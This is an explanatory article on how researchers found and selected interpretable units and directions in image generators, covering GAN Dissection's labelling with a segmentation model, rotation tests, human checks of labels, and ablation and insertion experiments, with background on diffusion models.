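# From GAN units to diffusion features: how interpretable units and directions were found and chosen

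## Units, directions and activations in image generators

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers into a picture. It has many layers, and each layer outputs thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these activations represent. They ask whether one activation, or a combination of several, corresponds to trees, smiles or the angle of a head, and whether changing it changes the picture to match.

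Generative adversarial networks (GANs) produce an image in a single pass, while diffusion models produce one by removing noise in many small steps. Around 2021, diffusion models overtook GANs in image quality on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Researchers looked for meaning inside GANs first. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) described *GAN Dissection* as, to their knowledge, the first systematic analysis of a GAN's internal representations, and much of the vocabulary below comes from that paper.

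### How a GAN generator builds an image

Training a GAN takes two networks. The generator receives a vector of random numbers, z, and outputs an image. The discriminator receives an image and outputs a score for how likely the image is to be a real training photograph. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate real images from generated ones, and adjusts the generator to make that separation harder. After training, only the generator is needed.

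Bau and colleagues dissected the Progressive GAN, which *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) introduced. In its full-size version, z has 512 numbers. The first layer turns them into a stack of 512 small grids, each 4 by 4. A convolution then computes a new stack from the old one. Each value in a new grid is a weighted sum over a 3 by 3 neighbourhood in all 512 old grids, after which the layer multiplies negative results by 0.2 and leaves positive ones unchanged. After every second convolution, the network doubles the resolution by copying each value into a 2 by 2 block. The grids grow from 4 by 4 to 1024 by 1024, while their number falls from 512 to 16. A last layer mixes the 16 grids into three, for red, green and blue.

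A *unit* is one channel of such a layer. Its *feature map* is the grid of values it takes for a particular image. A unit in an 8 by 8 layer has 64 activations per image, one for each patch. A convolution applies the same weights at every position, so a unit computes the same thing in the top left corner as in the bottom right. This makes it reasonable to enlarge a feature map, lay it over the finished image and see what the high values cover.

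Bau and colleagues split the generator at whichever layer they want to study. The early part, h, turns z into that layer's output, r = h(z), and the later part, f, turns r into the image, x = f(r). In a Progressive GAN, f has no other input, so r must hold everything the picture depends on. If the picture contains a tree, r must encode it, but it could do so in a few units that represent trees and little else, or in a pattern over all 512 units.

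Later GANs differ in how they take in the latent vector z, and the differences affect where researchers can look for controls:

- Progressive GAN feeds z into the first layer and nowhere else.
- BigGAN, which Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) introduced in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, splits z into one chunk per resolution and joins each chunk to a vector for the image class, and the result sets a gain and a bias for the channels at that resolution (a variant, BigGAN-deep, uses the whole of z each time).
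- StyleGAN, from Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, starts from a learned constant grid, passes z through an eight-layer network to get a second vector w, and computes from w a scale and an offset for every feature map at every layer.

In BigGAN and StyleGAN, the output of a middle layer no longer determines the image by itself, because later layers receive the latent vector again. Researchers can also intervene in more places, by changing z, w, the scale of one channel in one layer, or the activations themselves. Later work exploits StyleGAN's normalization. Each layer returns every channel to zero mean and unit variance before applying a new scale and offset, so a scale set at one layer governs only one convolution before the next layer overrides it.

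### How a diffusion model removes noise

A diffusion model learns from spoiled images. Take a training image x₀ and a grid of random noise ε of the same size, and mix them:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number t is the timestep. At t = 0 the image is clean and α is 1. As t rises towards its maximum T, often 1,000, α falls towards 0 and the mixture approaches pure noise. The network receives the noisy image and the timestep and predicts the noise. Training minimizes the squared difference between this prediction and the true noise ε. *Illumination and Shadows in Head Rotation* (2023) describes this as the full training task for one such model.

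To generate an image, the procedure runs in reverse. It starts from pure noise x_T, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats until t reaches 0. The original method, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), also adds fresh random noise at every step and needs the full run of steps. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, kept the training but changed the sampling. Their sampler, DDIM, can omit the fresh noise and skip timesteps, and it produced good images 10 to 50 times faster. *MAGiDiff* (2026), which applies diffusion to images of the Sun, gives the example of using about 50 steps instead of roughly 1,000.

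One DDIM step has two parts. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, write them as P_t and D_t, and without the random noise the step is:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t + D_t$$

$$P_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad D_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

Here ε_θ(x_t, t) is the network's noise prediction. P_t is the predicted clean image, an estimate of x₀ obtained by subtracting the predicted noise from x_t and rescaling. It is available at every timestep, blurry early on and sharper later. D_t is the predicted noise scaled to the slightly lower noise level of timestep t − 1. It points from the predicted clean image back towards the noisy one and keeps the sample from jumping straight to a poor early estimate.

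Suppose that for one pixel, √α_t is 0.6, √(1−α_t) is 0.8, the noisy value is 1.1, and the network's estimate of the noise is 1. Then P_t = (1.1 − 0.8)/0.6 = 0.5. If the two coefficients are 0.8 and 0.6 at the next timestep, the new pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. The image's contribution to the pixel rises from 0.3 to 0.4, and the noise's contribution falls from 0.8 to 0.6. This step is much larger than any real one.

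When the sampler adds no fresh noise, the starting noise x_T alone determines the final image, much as z does in a Progressive GAN. A researcher can therefore generate an image, generate it again from the same x_T with one activation changed, and attribute any difference to that change. Kwon and colleagues add that the deterministic sampler also runs backwards, from a real photograph to a starting noise that reproduces it almost perfectly, so the same experiments work on real images. But x_T is much larger than z. It has as many numbers as the image itself, 196,608 for a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, while a Progressive GAN's z has 512.

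### The U-Net and its bottleneck

The network that predicts the noise has usually been a U-Net. *U-Net* (2015) introduced the design for marking out regions in biomedical images. A contracting path repeatedly halves the resolution and doubles the number of channels, and an expansive path then raises the resolution again. The *bottleneck* sits between the two paths, where the resolution is lowest. *Skip connections* copy the feature maps at each resolution of the contracting path and stack them with those at the same resolution of the expansive path. Diffusion models keep this structure and add other parts, including a timestep signal in every block.

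Kwon and colleagues chose to edit images at the U-Net's bottleneck, and their name for its activations, h-space, is still used. The choice makes sense because the deepest feature maps have the coarsest grid, which suits them to large, meaningful changes more than to fine texture. Despite its name, though, the bottleneck need not hold everything the output depends on, because skip connections carry information around it, whereas in a Progressive GAN everything passes through every layer. Failing to find something in the bottleneck therefore does not show that the model lacks it.

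A second complication with diffusion models is that the denoiser runs at every timestep, with the same weights but a different input, whereas a GAN generator runs once per image. A channel in the bottleneck therefore produces a series of feature maps for each image, perhaps 50, and may not represent the same thing in all of them. A researcher who wants to change the channel must also decide at which timesteps to change it.

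Later models such as Stable Diffusion and its relatives run the U-Net on a compressed version of the image instead of on pixels, and feed in the text prompt through extra layers. Other later models replace the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture behind language models, which has no such narrow middle layer. *Conditional Image Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, credited these diffusion transformers with better image quality than all earlier diffusion models for a similar amount of computation. Papers on these newer models often use the word "neuron" for a single coordinate of a layer. Depending on the paper, that coordinate may be a convolutional channel or one output of a fully connected layer.

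### Units and directions

At any one position in the grid, a layer with 512 units outputs 512 numbers. Think of them as a point in a space with 512 axes, the layer's activation space. A unit is one of those axes. A *direction* is any vector in the space, so it can mix all 512 units in whatever proportions one likes. Every unit is a direction, but hardly any directions are units. (The phrase "direction pointing to x_t", which the diffusion literature uses for D_t, is about the noisy images themselves and has nothing to do with this.)

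A simple example with two layers, A and B, each with two units, shows why the distinction between units and directions matters. A patch of the picture may contain a tree, a building, both or neither. In layer A, a tree adds 1 to unit 1 and a building adds 1 to unit 2. In layer B, a tree adds 1 to both units, while a building adds 1 to unit 1 and subtracts 1 from unit 2.

| The patch contains | Layer A (unit 1, unit 2) | Layer B (unit 1, unit 2) |
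|---|---|---|
| neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| a tree | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| a building | 0, 1 | 1, −1 |
| both | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

Checking layer A one unit at a time finds the tree, because unit 1 is on exactly when the patch has a tree. The same search fails in layer B, because no threshold on either unit separates patches with a tree from patches without one. Unit 1 has the same value for a lone building as for a lone tree, and unit 2 is 0 both when the patch is empty and when it has a tree and a building. But the sum of the two units is 2 with a tree and 0 without, so the tree can be read off along the diagonal instead of along either unit's axis.

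Editing has the same problem. Raising unit 1 of layer B alone moves the activations half the way towards a tree and half the way towards a building. This is *entanglement*, where one control changes several things at once. Here it comes entirely from the choice of control, because the layer itself fully separates the two objects.

There is no reason to expect individual axes of the latent vector z to match concepts. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that z comes from a distribution with the same spread in every direction, so its axes are no more special than random directions. The case is a little better for units inside the network, because the step that shrinks negative values and StyleGAN's rescaling both act on each unit separately. This distinguishes single units from arbitrary combinations of them and is a reason to look at units first, but it doesn't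 guarantee that each unit will match one concept. Bau and colleagues started with single units and found that objects tend to depend on more than one.

### Why every study needs a selection rule

One person could inspect all the units in a 512-unit layer in a day or two, but the layer also has about 4 × 10³⁵ possible sets of twenty units and infinitely many directions. A diffusion model has such candidates at every timestep. Nobody can inspect them all, so every study has a *selection rule*, a procedure that picks the few units or directions it reports, whether or not it is described as one.

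Researchers have used very different rules to choose units and directions. They have kept the units whose feature maps best match a labelled object, the directions along which activations vary most, the directions trained to match a text description, and the entries in a dictionary that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, learned from the activations. Often a person then looks through the results and keeps the ones that make sense. Each rule can find controls that work, but each also misses some. For example, a search over units alone would miss the tree in layer B.

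How researchers select units or directions also affects what the selected ones seem to prove. The segmentation model that Bau and colleagues used, a network that labels the pixels of an image, covers 336 object classes. One layer of 512 units therefore gives 172,032 pairs of unit and class, and the best match will look impressive partly because it was picked from so many. A striking example shows that such a unit or direction exists. To judge how common they are in the layer, and whether "interpretable" fairly describes the rest, readers need to know how the researchers chose the example and how many candidates they passed over.

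## Labelling GAN units with a segmentation model, 2017–2018

The method for labelling GAN units came from work on image classifiers. Researchers had been interpreting a classifier's units by hand, looking at the images that activated each unit most strongly and writing down what the highlighted patches had in common. This takes too long for a network with thousands of units. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the job by checking every unit against a large collection of images whose contents were already outlined and named.

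The collection, called Broden, merges five existing datasets and covers 1,197 concepts, from scenes and objects to materials, textures and colours. For each unit, the researchers set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all images, and the positions above it form the unit's mask. The researchers measure the mask's overlap with each concept's outlined regions using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. A unit is labelled as a detector for the concept with the highest IoU if that IoU is above 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts with at least one detector, so ten "road" units add only one to the score.

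The main test case was a version of AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. AlexNet is a small classifier by today's standards, and its last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 units. According to 2017 slides from MIT CSAIL, the group's laboratory, 81 of these units are object detectors, covering 40 different objects.

### Rotating the axes

Finding 81 object detectors may not show that units are special. Most directions in the layer's activation space might line up with some concept, and units might do so only because they are directions too. Earlier work on classifiers had found no difference between single high-level units and random combinations of them. *Network Dissection* took this as the default assumption and tested it.

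The test applies a random rotation, Q, to the 256-dimensional activation space of conv5. At every position in the image, Q turns the 256 activations into 256 new numbers, each a weighted mix of all the old ones, with a typical weight of about 1/16. The researchers then label the new numbers as if they were units. The rotation loses no information, because a network that undoes it before the next layer gives the same classifications. In the toy example above, rotating layer A by 45 degrees produces something very like layer B, where the tree is still present but no single unit represents it.

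The number of matched concepts fell by 80% after the rotation, but it should have stayed about the same if interpretable directions were everywhere. With partial rotations, the layer matched fewer concepts the further the axes were turned.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The number of detectors fell in both, and fell further in the scene network, which had more to begin with. To check that a network can work with rotated activations, they froze the lower layers, retrained the upper ones, and got 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it. You therefore can't infer much from a network's accuracy about whether its units will be interpretable.

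In these classifiers, individual units match more concepts than random directions do, but it is less clear why. One clue is that AlexNet's units matched far fewer concepts when the researchers trained it with batch normalization, which standardizes each layer's activations. They guessed that batch normalization makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training.

A random direction is a weak comparison, though, because it mixes all 256 units in arbitrary proportions and isn't chosen to match a concept. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) made a fairer comparison, between the best single unit for a concept and a combination of units learned for it. For each of 682 Broden concepts with outlines, Fong and Vedaldi learned a weight for every unit in a layer, so that the weighted sum of the thresholded units marked out the concept. They chose the single unit and the weights on one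 set of images and scored both on another, a precaution *Network Dissection* had not taken.

The learned combinations did better on average than single units. They scored up to four times as high for some colours, even though one might expect a single unit to handle a colour. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, outlining worked best with about 8 units for parts and materials, about 16 for objects and about 128 for colours. Fong and Vedaldi also found that many units contribute to several concepts, partly because a layer usually has far fewer units than there are things to represent.

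The two results are compatible, since single units match concepts much better than random directions do, and directions fitted to a concept match it better still. But this evidence comes only from classifiers. Bau and colleagues did not repeat the rotation test on generators, so *GAN Dissection* shows that many GAN units match objects, but not that they match them better than other directions in the same layer do.

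### From a feature map to a label

Unlike Broden's photographs, generated images don't come with their objects outlined by hand. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues therefore outlined them with their segmentation model, which was trained on hand-labelled scenes. The model recognizes 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. They also split every object class into top, bottom, left and right halves, so that a unit could match, say, the top of a sofa.

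Labelling one unit goes like this:

1. Generate images from random latent vectors z. The published IoU values for example units come from samples of 1,000 images.
2. Run the segmentation model on every image. For each concept c, this gives a mask s_c(x) of the pixels that belong to it.
3. Take the unit's feature map for each image and enlarge it to the size of the image.
4. Apply a threshold, keeping the pixels where the enlarged feature map is above it. These pixels are the unit's mask.
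5. Compute the IoU between the unit's mask and the concept's mask over all the images.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every concept and give the unit the name of the one with the highest IoU.

In symbols, for unit u and concept c, the score is:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\left|\,(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x)\,\right|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\left|\,(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x)\,\right|}$$

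Here r_u^↑ is the enlarged feature map, t_{u,c} is the threshold, ∧ keeps the pixels in both masks, ∨ keeps the pixels in either, and the bars count them. 𝔼_z is an average over generated images. The formula averages before dividing, so the score is not an average of per-image scores. An image with no sofa still lowers the score if the unit is active in it, because those pixels increase the denominator.

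Suppose a unit's mask has 40 pixels, a sofa has 50, and they share 20. Together they cover 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 pixels, so the IoU is 20/70, or 0.29. Half of the mask is on the sofa, and the mask misses 30 of the sofa's 50 pixels. Bau and colleagues chose a sofa unit with the same score as an illustration, though such a match may look poor.

The threshold follows a rule of its own:

$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(r_u^{\uparrow} > t;\; s_c(x))}{H(r_u^{\uparrow} > t,\; s_c(x))}$$

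The top of the fraction, I, is the mutual information between the two masks, which measures how much knowing whether a pixel is in one mask tells you about whether it is in the other. The bottom, H, is their joint entropy, the total uncertainty about both. The ratio, called the information quality ratio, is 0 for unrelated masks and 1 for identical ones. (It is also 1 when one mask is the exact reverse of the other, but then the IoU is 0.)

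If the sofa is in an image of 1,000 pixels and that image is the whole sample, a 40-pixel mask gives a ratio of about 0.11. Raising the threshold until the mask shrinks to 25 pixels, 18 of them on the sofa, increases the ratio to about 0.16, so the higher threshold is the better choice under the rule. In this case the IoU also rises, from 0.29 to 18/57, or 0.32. The researchers choose the threshold on a separate set of images, which limits how closely it can fit chance patterns in the sample.

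Because the threshold depends on the concept, a unit has a different mask for each concept it is compared with, whereas *Network Dissection* gave each unit one mask for all concepts. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) returned to a single threshold per unit, this time keeping the top 1% of activations, so that the same procedure could be used for both classifiers and GANs.

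The fixed threshold is simpler, but it can leave a unit unlabelled even if the unit perfectly tracks a large object, such as the walls of a room. A mask that covers 1% of all pixels can overlap any object on at most 1% of all pixels. If the object fills more than a quarter of the picture area on average, the IoU stays below the 2020 cut-off of 0.04, even if every pixel in the mask is on the object.

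### How little overlap the cut-off demands

Every unit has a best-matching concept, even if the match is poor, so the method needs a minimum score. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues count a unit as matching a class when the IoU is above 0.05 and the pixel accuracy is above 0.75. Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels that both masks include or both leave out.

The 40-pixel mask and the 50-pixel sofa have an IoU of 4/86, just under the 0.05 threshold, if they share 4 pixels, and 5/85, just over it, if they share 5. The unit can therefore pass with 35 of its 40 pixels outside the sofa. Pixel accuracy hardly helps. With 5 shared pixels in a 1,000-pixel image, the two masks disagree on 80 pixels, so the accuracy is 92%, mostly from background that neither mask includes.

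With larger regions, even unrelated masks can pass. If a unit's mask covers 10% of the image area and sofas independently cover 15%, the two share 1.5% by chance and together cover 23.5%. Their IoU is then 0.064 and they agree on 78% of the pixels, so they clear both cut-offs. A unit that matches by accident would probably score higher on some other class, and the threshold rule wouldn't necessarily produce these particular masks. Still, an IoU of 0.06 is weak evidence that a unit represents anything, especially as the label is the best match among several hundred candidates.

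This affects counts of "interpretable units", which include units scoring barely above 0.05. It doesn't affect units with high scores, because an IoU of 0.3 is hard to get by accident unless both regions are very large. The 2017 paper reported that changing the cut-off changed how many detectors each network had, but the order of the networks stayed stable. Such counts are therefore safer for comparing layers or models than for estimating what share of a network is interpretable.

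### What the labels showed

The best example in *GAN Dissection* is unit 65 in layer 3 of a generator trained on dining rooms. The unit matches tables with an IoU of 0.34. These tables differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, so the unit does not respond to just one pattern of pixels. Unit 37 in layer 4 of a living-room generator matches sofas with an IoU of 0.29.

Unit 65 is one of 31 units, out of 512 in the dining-room layer, that match tables or parts of tables, so calling it "the table unit" would be misleading. In the living-room layer, 65 of the 512 units match sofas. A unit's label doesn't establish that the generator needs that unit, since others with the same label may do similar work.

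Units in different layers of the generator match different kinds of things. Bau and colleagues labelled the units in all 14 internal convolutional layers of the living-room model. In the first layer, almost no units matched an object, apart from two that tended towards ceilings. Matches with objects and their parts were concentrated in layers 4 to 7. From layer 10 onwards, units mostly matched materials, edges and colours. In classifiers, by contrast, most object detectors are in the last convolutional layers. This difference makes sense because a classifier turns pixels into a category, while a generator has to lay out the scene before it can fill in the details.

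A layer's resolution also affects its units' IoU scores. Layer 4 works on an 8 by 8 grid, so in a 256-pixel image each activation covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Even a unit that responded only to chair legs would have a mask much thicker than the legs, which would lower its IoU. Differences in IoU between layers therefore reflect both what the units represent and how finely they can outline it.

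Generators trained on different scenes had different units, although none was trained with object labels. The kitchen model had units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and the conference-room model had separate units for people's heads and bodies. Bau and colleagues found units for trees, domes, grass and towers in layer 4 of a church generator.

The researchers also compared three ways of training a Progressive GAN. To the baseline, they first added minibatch statistics, which give the discriminator a measure of how much the images in a batch vary and so help it detect a generator that produces near-copies. This raised the number of different objects, parts and materials that units matched by more than 40%. Adding pixelwise normalization, which rescales the activations at each position, raised the number of matching units by another 19%. The images also became more realistic.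 In a separate bedroom model, the number of matching units grew during training.

Bau and colleagues interpret the increase during training as a sign that the model gradually learns the structure of a bedroom. They may well be right, but part of the increase could come from the segmentation model. It learned from photographs of real scenes, so it should recognize objects more reliably as the generated images get better. Units could then match more concepts even if they had changed little, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the counts alone.

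### Checking the labels against people

To see whether the labels made sense, Bau and colleagues ran a human study on all 512 units in layer 4 of the living-room generator. Online workers saw the images that activated a unit most, with the active patches highlighted, and described the patches in one or two words. Each unit got 5 to 9 descriptions, 3,728 in total. If at least half of a unit's descriptions used the same word, the researchers counted the unit as interpretable to people.

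| Units in the layer | Number |
|---|---|
| All units | 512 |
| Named consistently by people | 201 |
| Of these, also labelled by the method (IoU above 0.05) | 154 |
| Of these, given the same word by both | 104 |

Most of the 50 disagreements over wording were small. For example, the method's label was "ottoman" where people chose "sofa", or "painting" where they chose "picture". A second round of workers judged whether each label was accurate, and most of them approved 149 of the method's 154 labels and all 201 of the human labels.

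At 149 out of 154, the method looks nearly perfect, but that leaves out the 47 units that people could name and the method could not. Counting those as misses, it gave an acceptable label to 149 of 201 units, or 74%. That is close to the result for classifiers. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, people found 194 of the 256 units interpretable, and *Network Dissection* gave 71% of those a label that raters accepted, against 91% for labels written by people. (In the first layer, its labels were acceptable for only 37%.)

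A larger gap is that the comparison leaves out the other 311 units, for which people had no consistent word. The method may have given some of them confident labels anyway, and those labels would add to the count of interpretable units. The study is good evidence that the method agrees with people about units that people can name, but it doesn't measure how often the method labels units that people can't, or whether those labels mean anything.

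### When the top images mislead

In five cases, the method assigned labels with high confidence that human raters thought were wrong. One was a unit that people labelled "sofa" and the method labelled "ceiling". People saw mostly sofas in the highlighted patches of the 20 images that activated the unit most. The method used 1,000 images, and across those the unit was active on ceilings more than on anything else.

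"Sofa" describes the unit at its strongest, in 2% of the images, while "ceiling" describes where it is usually above its threshold. The top 20 images are therefore a poor guide to how changing the unit would affect ordinary images. But the study judged the method against the top images, so it recorded "ceiling" as an error.

Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in their rotated classifier. One random combination of units seemed to detect heads, and its top images looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit for heads. Fong and Vedaldi objected more generally that a unit's strongest responses can favour easily interpreted cases that don't represent its average behaviour. Top images still give a useful first idea of a unit, but they can make almost any unit look more consistent than it is.

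### When the segmentation model has no word, or the wrong one

Unit 11 in the same living-room layer consistently responds to letterboxing, the white bars at the top and bottom of some pictures. People noticed this, but the method gave the unit no confident label because the segmentation model has no class for white bars. Missing classes like this one account for some of the 47 units that only people could name.

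The method can only find concepts in its vocabulary. A unit that detects letterboxing goes unlabelled and counts as uninterpretable, just like a unit that responds to nothing in particular. *Network Dissection* includes the same warning about Broden. A unit can also get a different label from the one people would give it. One AlexNet unit that people described as a "windows" detector was labelled "chequered", a texture in Broden that windows with many panes resemble. A larger vocabulary will label more units, but someone still has to include a concept before the method can find it. By 2020, Bau and colleagues had a vocabulary of 1,825 concepts, most of them parts of objects. In layer 5 of a kitchen generator, they counted 41 units for parts, 19 for whole objects, 6 for colours and 1 for a material.

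Unrealistic images cause a different kind of error, because the segmentation model misreads them. Bau and colleagues also tried the method on a WGAN-GP, an older and less realistic bedroom generator. Its bedrooms were so distorted that the method labelled some units "sky", "ground" and "building". To fix this, they dropped units that tend to be active in unrealistic images. For each unit, they generated 200,000 images, kept the 10,000 that activated it most, and compared these with real photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure that is lower when two sets of images are more alike. Ignoring units with an FID of 55 or more removed spurious labels such as "sky" and "building".

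The filter works, but it is another choice that affects which units are listed as interpretable. The researchers acknowledge that the right cut-off depends on the images the model is meant to produce, and a dropped unit might still have an understandable effect in an ugly picture.

Even on good images, the segmentation model is often inaccurate. Bau and colleagues reported in 2020 that its IoU averaged 54.2% for materials, but only 28.8% for parts and 23.4% for objects. Those averages weight rare and common classes equally, so the model probably does better on common objects such as tables and sofas. Still, a unit's IoU of 0.34 for tables measures only its agreement with the model's table labels. Most random labelling errors will lower that score, but a systematic error, such as always including the rug under the table, could raise it for a unit that responds to rugs.

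A good label also doesn't show how much an object's appearance depends on the unit. In the kitchen generator, unit 314 matches parts of windows. Bau and colleagues tried to separate 800 images with large windows from 800 without by checking whether the unit's highest activation passed a set level. This worked 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the generator often produced large windows while unit 314 stayed inactive, which suggests that other units can produce them too. Finding out which units the generator uses for windows requires switching units off and checking whether the windows disappear.

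## Switching GAN units off and on to test cause, 2018–2020

A unit's activation can match where trees appear in an image without helping to produce them. A generator computes its activations before the image, so a tree in the image can't have caused the activation, but both depend on the latent vector z. When some units help produce a tree, another unit in the same layer may activate along with them even though later layers barely use it. That unit would have a high IoU for trees, but switching it off would not remove any of them.

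*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites an earlier finding that removing units selective for one class does no more damage to a classifier's overall accuracy than removing other units. This gave researchers a reason to doubt that a unit's selectivity shows how much it matters to the network. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues labelled units, then forced units to fixed values and measured how the objects in the image changed.

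### Ablation, insertion and the average causal effect

Both interventions act on a set of units U at a set of positions P in one layer. *Ablation* sets the activations of those units at those positions to zero. *Insertion* sets them to a constant, k. All other activations in the layer keep their values, and the later layers turn the result into an image, x_a after ablation and x_i after insertion. (Zero is a convention for "off". It isn't the lowest possible value, because activations in a Progressive GAN can be negative.)

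The constant k has one value for each unit and depends on the object class. For trees, it is the unit's average activation at positions where the image contains a tree, with more weight on positions that trees cover more fully. Setting every unit in the layer to its value in k at some position tends to produce a tree there, as expected, because this copies a typical tree's activations into that place. It is more useful to find which of the units are enough to produce the tree.

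The *average causal effect* (ACE) of the units U on class c is:

$$\delta_{U\to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

Here s_c is the segmentation model's mask for the class, and the average runs over images and positions. Bau and colleagues then divide by the class's normal share of the image to compare rare classes with common ones.

Suppose trees normally cover 10% of the pixels, but 30% after insertion and 5% after ablation. The difference between insertion and ablation is 25 percentage points, and dividing by the normal 10 gives a normalized effect of 2.5. Insertion contributes 2.0 of this and ablation 0.5. Ablation can't contribute more than 1, because it can't remove more trees than there are, while insertion could contribute 9 if trees filled the picture.

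A set of units that raised trees to 35% when inserted but removed no trees when ablated would also score 2.5. A high ACE therefore doesn't show that the generator needs those units to make trees. The share of an object's pixels that disappear after ablation measures this more directly, and Bau and colleagues report it for their removal experiments.

### Searching for sets of units

There are too many possible sets of 20 units to test them all, so the researchers give each unit u a weight, α_u, between 0 and 1, which sets how strongly they intervene on it. Partial ablation multiplies the unit's activation by 1 − α_u, and partial insertion moves the activation a fraction α_u of the way towards k. If a unit's activation is 2, its k is 10 and its weight is 0.5, ablation gives 1 and insertion gives 6.

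They then look for the weights that minimize:

$$-\delta_{\alpha\to c} + \lambda\,\lVert\alpha\rVert_2$$

The left-hand term rewards a large causal effect. The other term penalizes large weights to keep the set of units small, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, and after each step the procedure forces them back into the range from 0 to 1.

For a rare object such as a church door, most positions would be useless to the search because they are in sky or grass, where doors don't occur. The search therefore takes half of its sample from positions that already contain a door, and half from positions that don't but would if every unit in the layer were set to k there.

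Each unit's starting weight is its labelling score, the IoU for the class, divided by the highest IoU of any unit. If the best tree unit has an IoU of 0.34, its weight starts at 1, and the weight of a unit with an IoU of 0.17 starts at 0.5. After the optimization, the researchers keep the 20 units with the largest weights and set the other weights to zero.

The causal search begins with the correlational ranking. A unit that overlaps poorly with trees starts with a weight near zero, and reaches the top 20 only if the optimization raises that weight. The same segmentation model supplies the starting weights and the measure of success, so a systematic error in its tree labels would affect both. The number 20 is a convention chosen to make classes and models comparable, and is not an estimate of how many tree units a generator has.

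Bau and colleagues tested whether the search was worthwhile by removing progressively more units from a church generator, in order of either optimized weight or IoU. They report that ordering by optimized weight had a stronger effect on trees, but they show the size of the difference only as curves in a graph.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau and colleagues went back to the simpler rule of ranking units by IoU alone. They ablated the top 20 units for trees in layer 4 of a church generator, which removed 53.3% of the tree pixels over 10,000 images. The labels do pick out units that affect trees, but nearly half of the tree area remains without them. The main text gives no figure for removing 20 random units instead. The buildings stayed as they were, which is the evidence that the effect is specific to trees.

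The new image showed walls and windows where a tree had disappeared. Bau and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the generator computes more of the scene than it shows. That is possible, but the later layers run again after the ablation with different input, so they could be filling the gap with a plausible wall that no layer had computed before.

### Which objects could be removed

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues tested five object classes in a generator of conference rooms. For each class, they ablated 20 of the layer's 512 units and measured the effect over 1,000 images. Most of the people, curtains and windows disappeared. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared completely.

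The result also depended on the type of room. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. In some scenes, windows became smaller or fewer, or the generator replaced them with something similar, such as a painting.

The researchers hypothesize that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned no alternative to it. A room without chairs is hardly a conference room, and they note that modern building codes require windows in bedrooms, so a GAN trained on pictures of these rooms would have seen few exceptions.

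Redundancy could also explain these results. The labelling showed that a single layer can have dozens of units for one kind of object. If the conference-room generator spreads tables over many units, ablating 20 will leave many others that can still produce them. Both explanations could be true, and a test with a fixed set of 20 units can't distinguish them. The claim that tables cannot be removed is therefore supported only for ablating 20 units in one layer.

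### Doors on buildings and doors in the sky

To test insertion, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units in layer 4 of the church generator to k at a single position, which corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels in the image.

Inserting the same values on different buildings often produced a door that suited each building in size, orientation, material and style. An existing door could become larger. At most positions, though, the insertion had no visible effect. Windows and brickwork were good places for a new door, but none ever appeared in trees or sky.

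In 2020, Bau and colleagues repeated the test with small changes. They chose the 20 units by IoU for doors, set each to the threshold that marks its top 1% of activations, and tried every position in 10,000 images. The best place for a door was again on top of an existing window, and adding one to a tree or the sky was nearly impossible. So the dependence on context doesn't result from using the units that the causal search found, or from the value k.

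*On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the same study, describes how the researchers traced door insertions through the later layers to find where doors inserted in the sky disappeared. For each channel in each later layer, they measured how much the insertion changed the activations, divided this by the channel's average magnitude, and averaged the results over the channels. The change grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. In layer 14, the last internal layer, it was larger when the insertion was near a building than near trees or sky.

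The trace shows that the later layers respond differently to the same input depending on what surrounds it. It doesn't show how, and Bau and colleagues list why a door can't go in the sky among the questions they couldn't answer.

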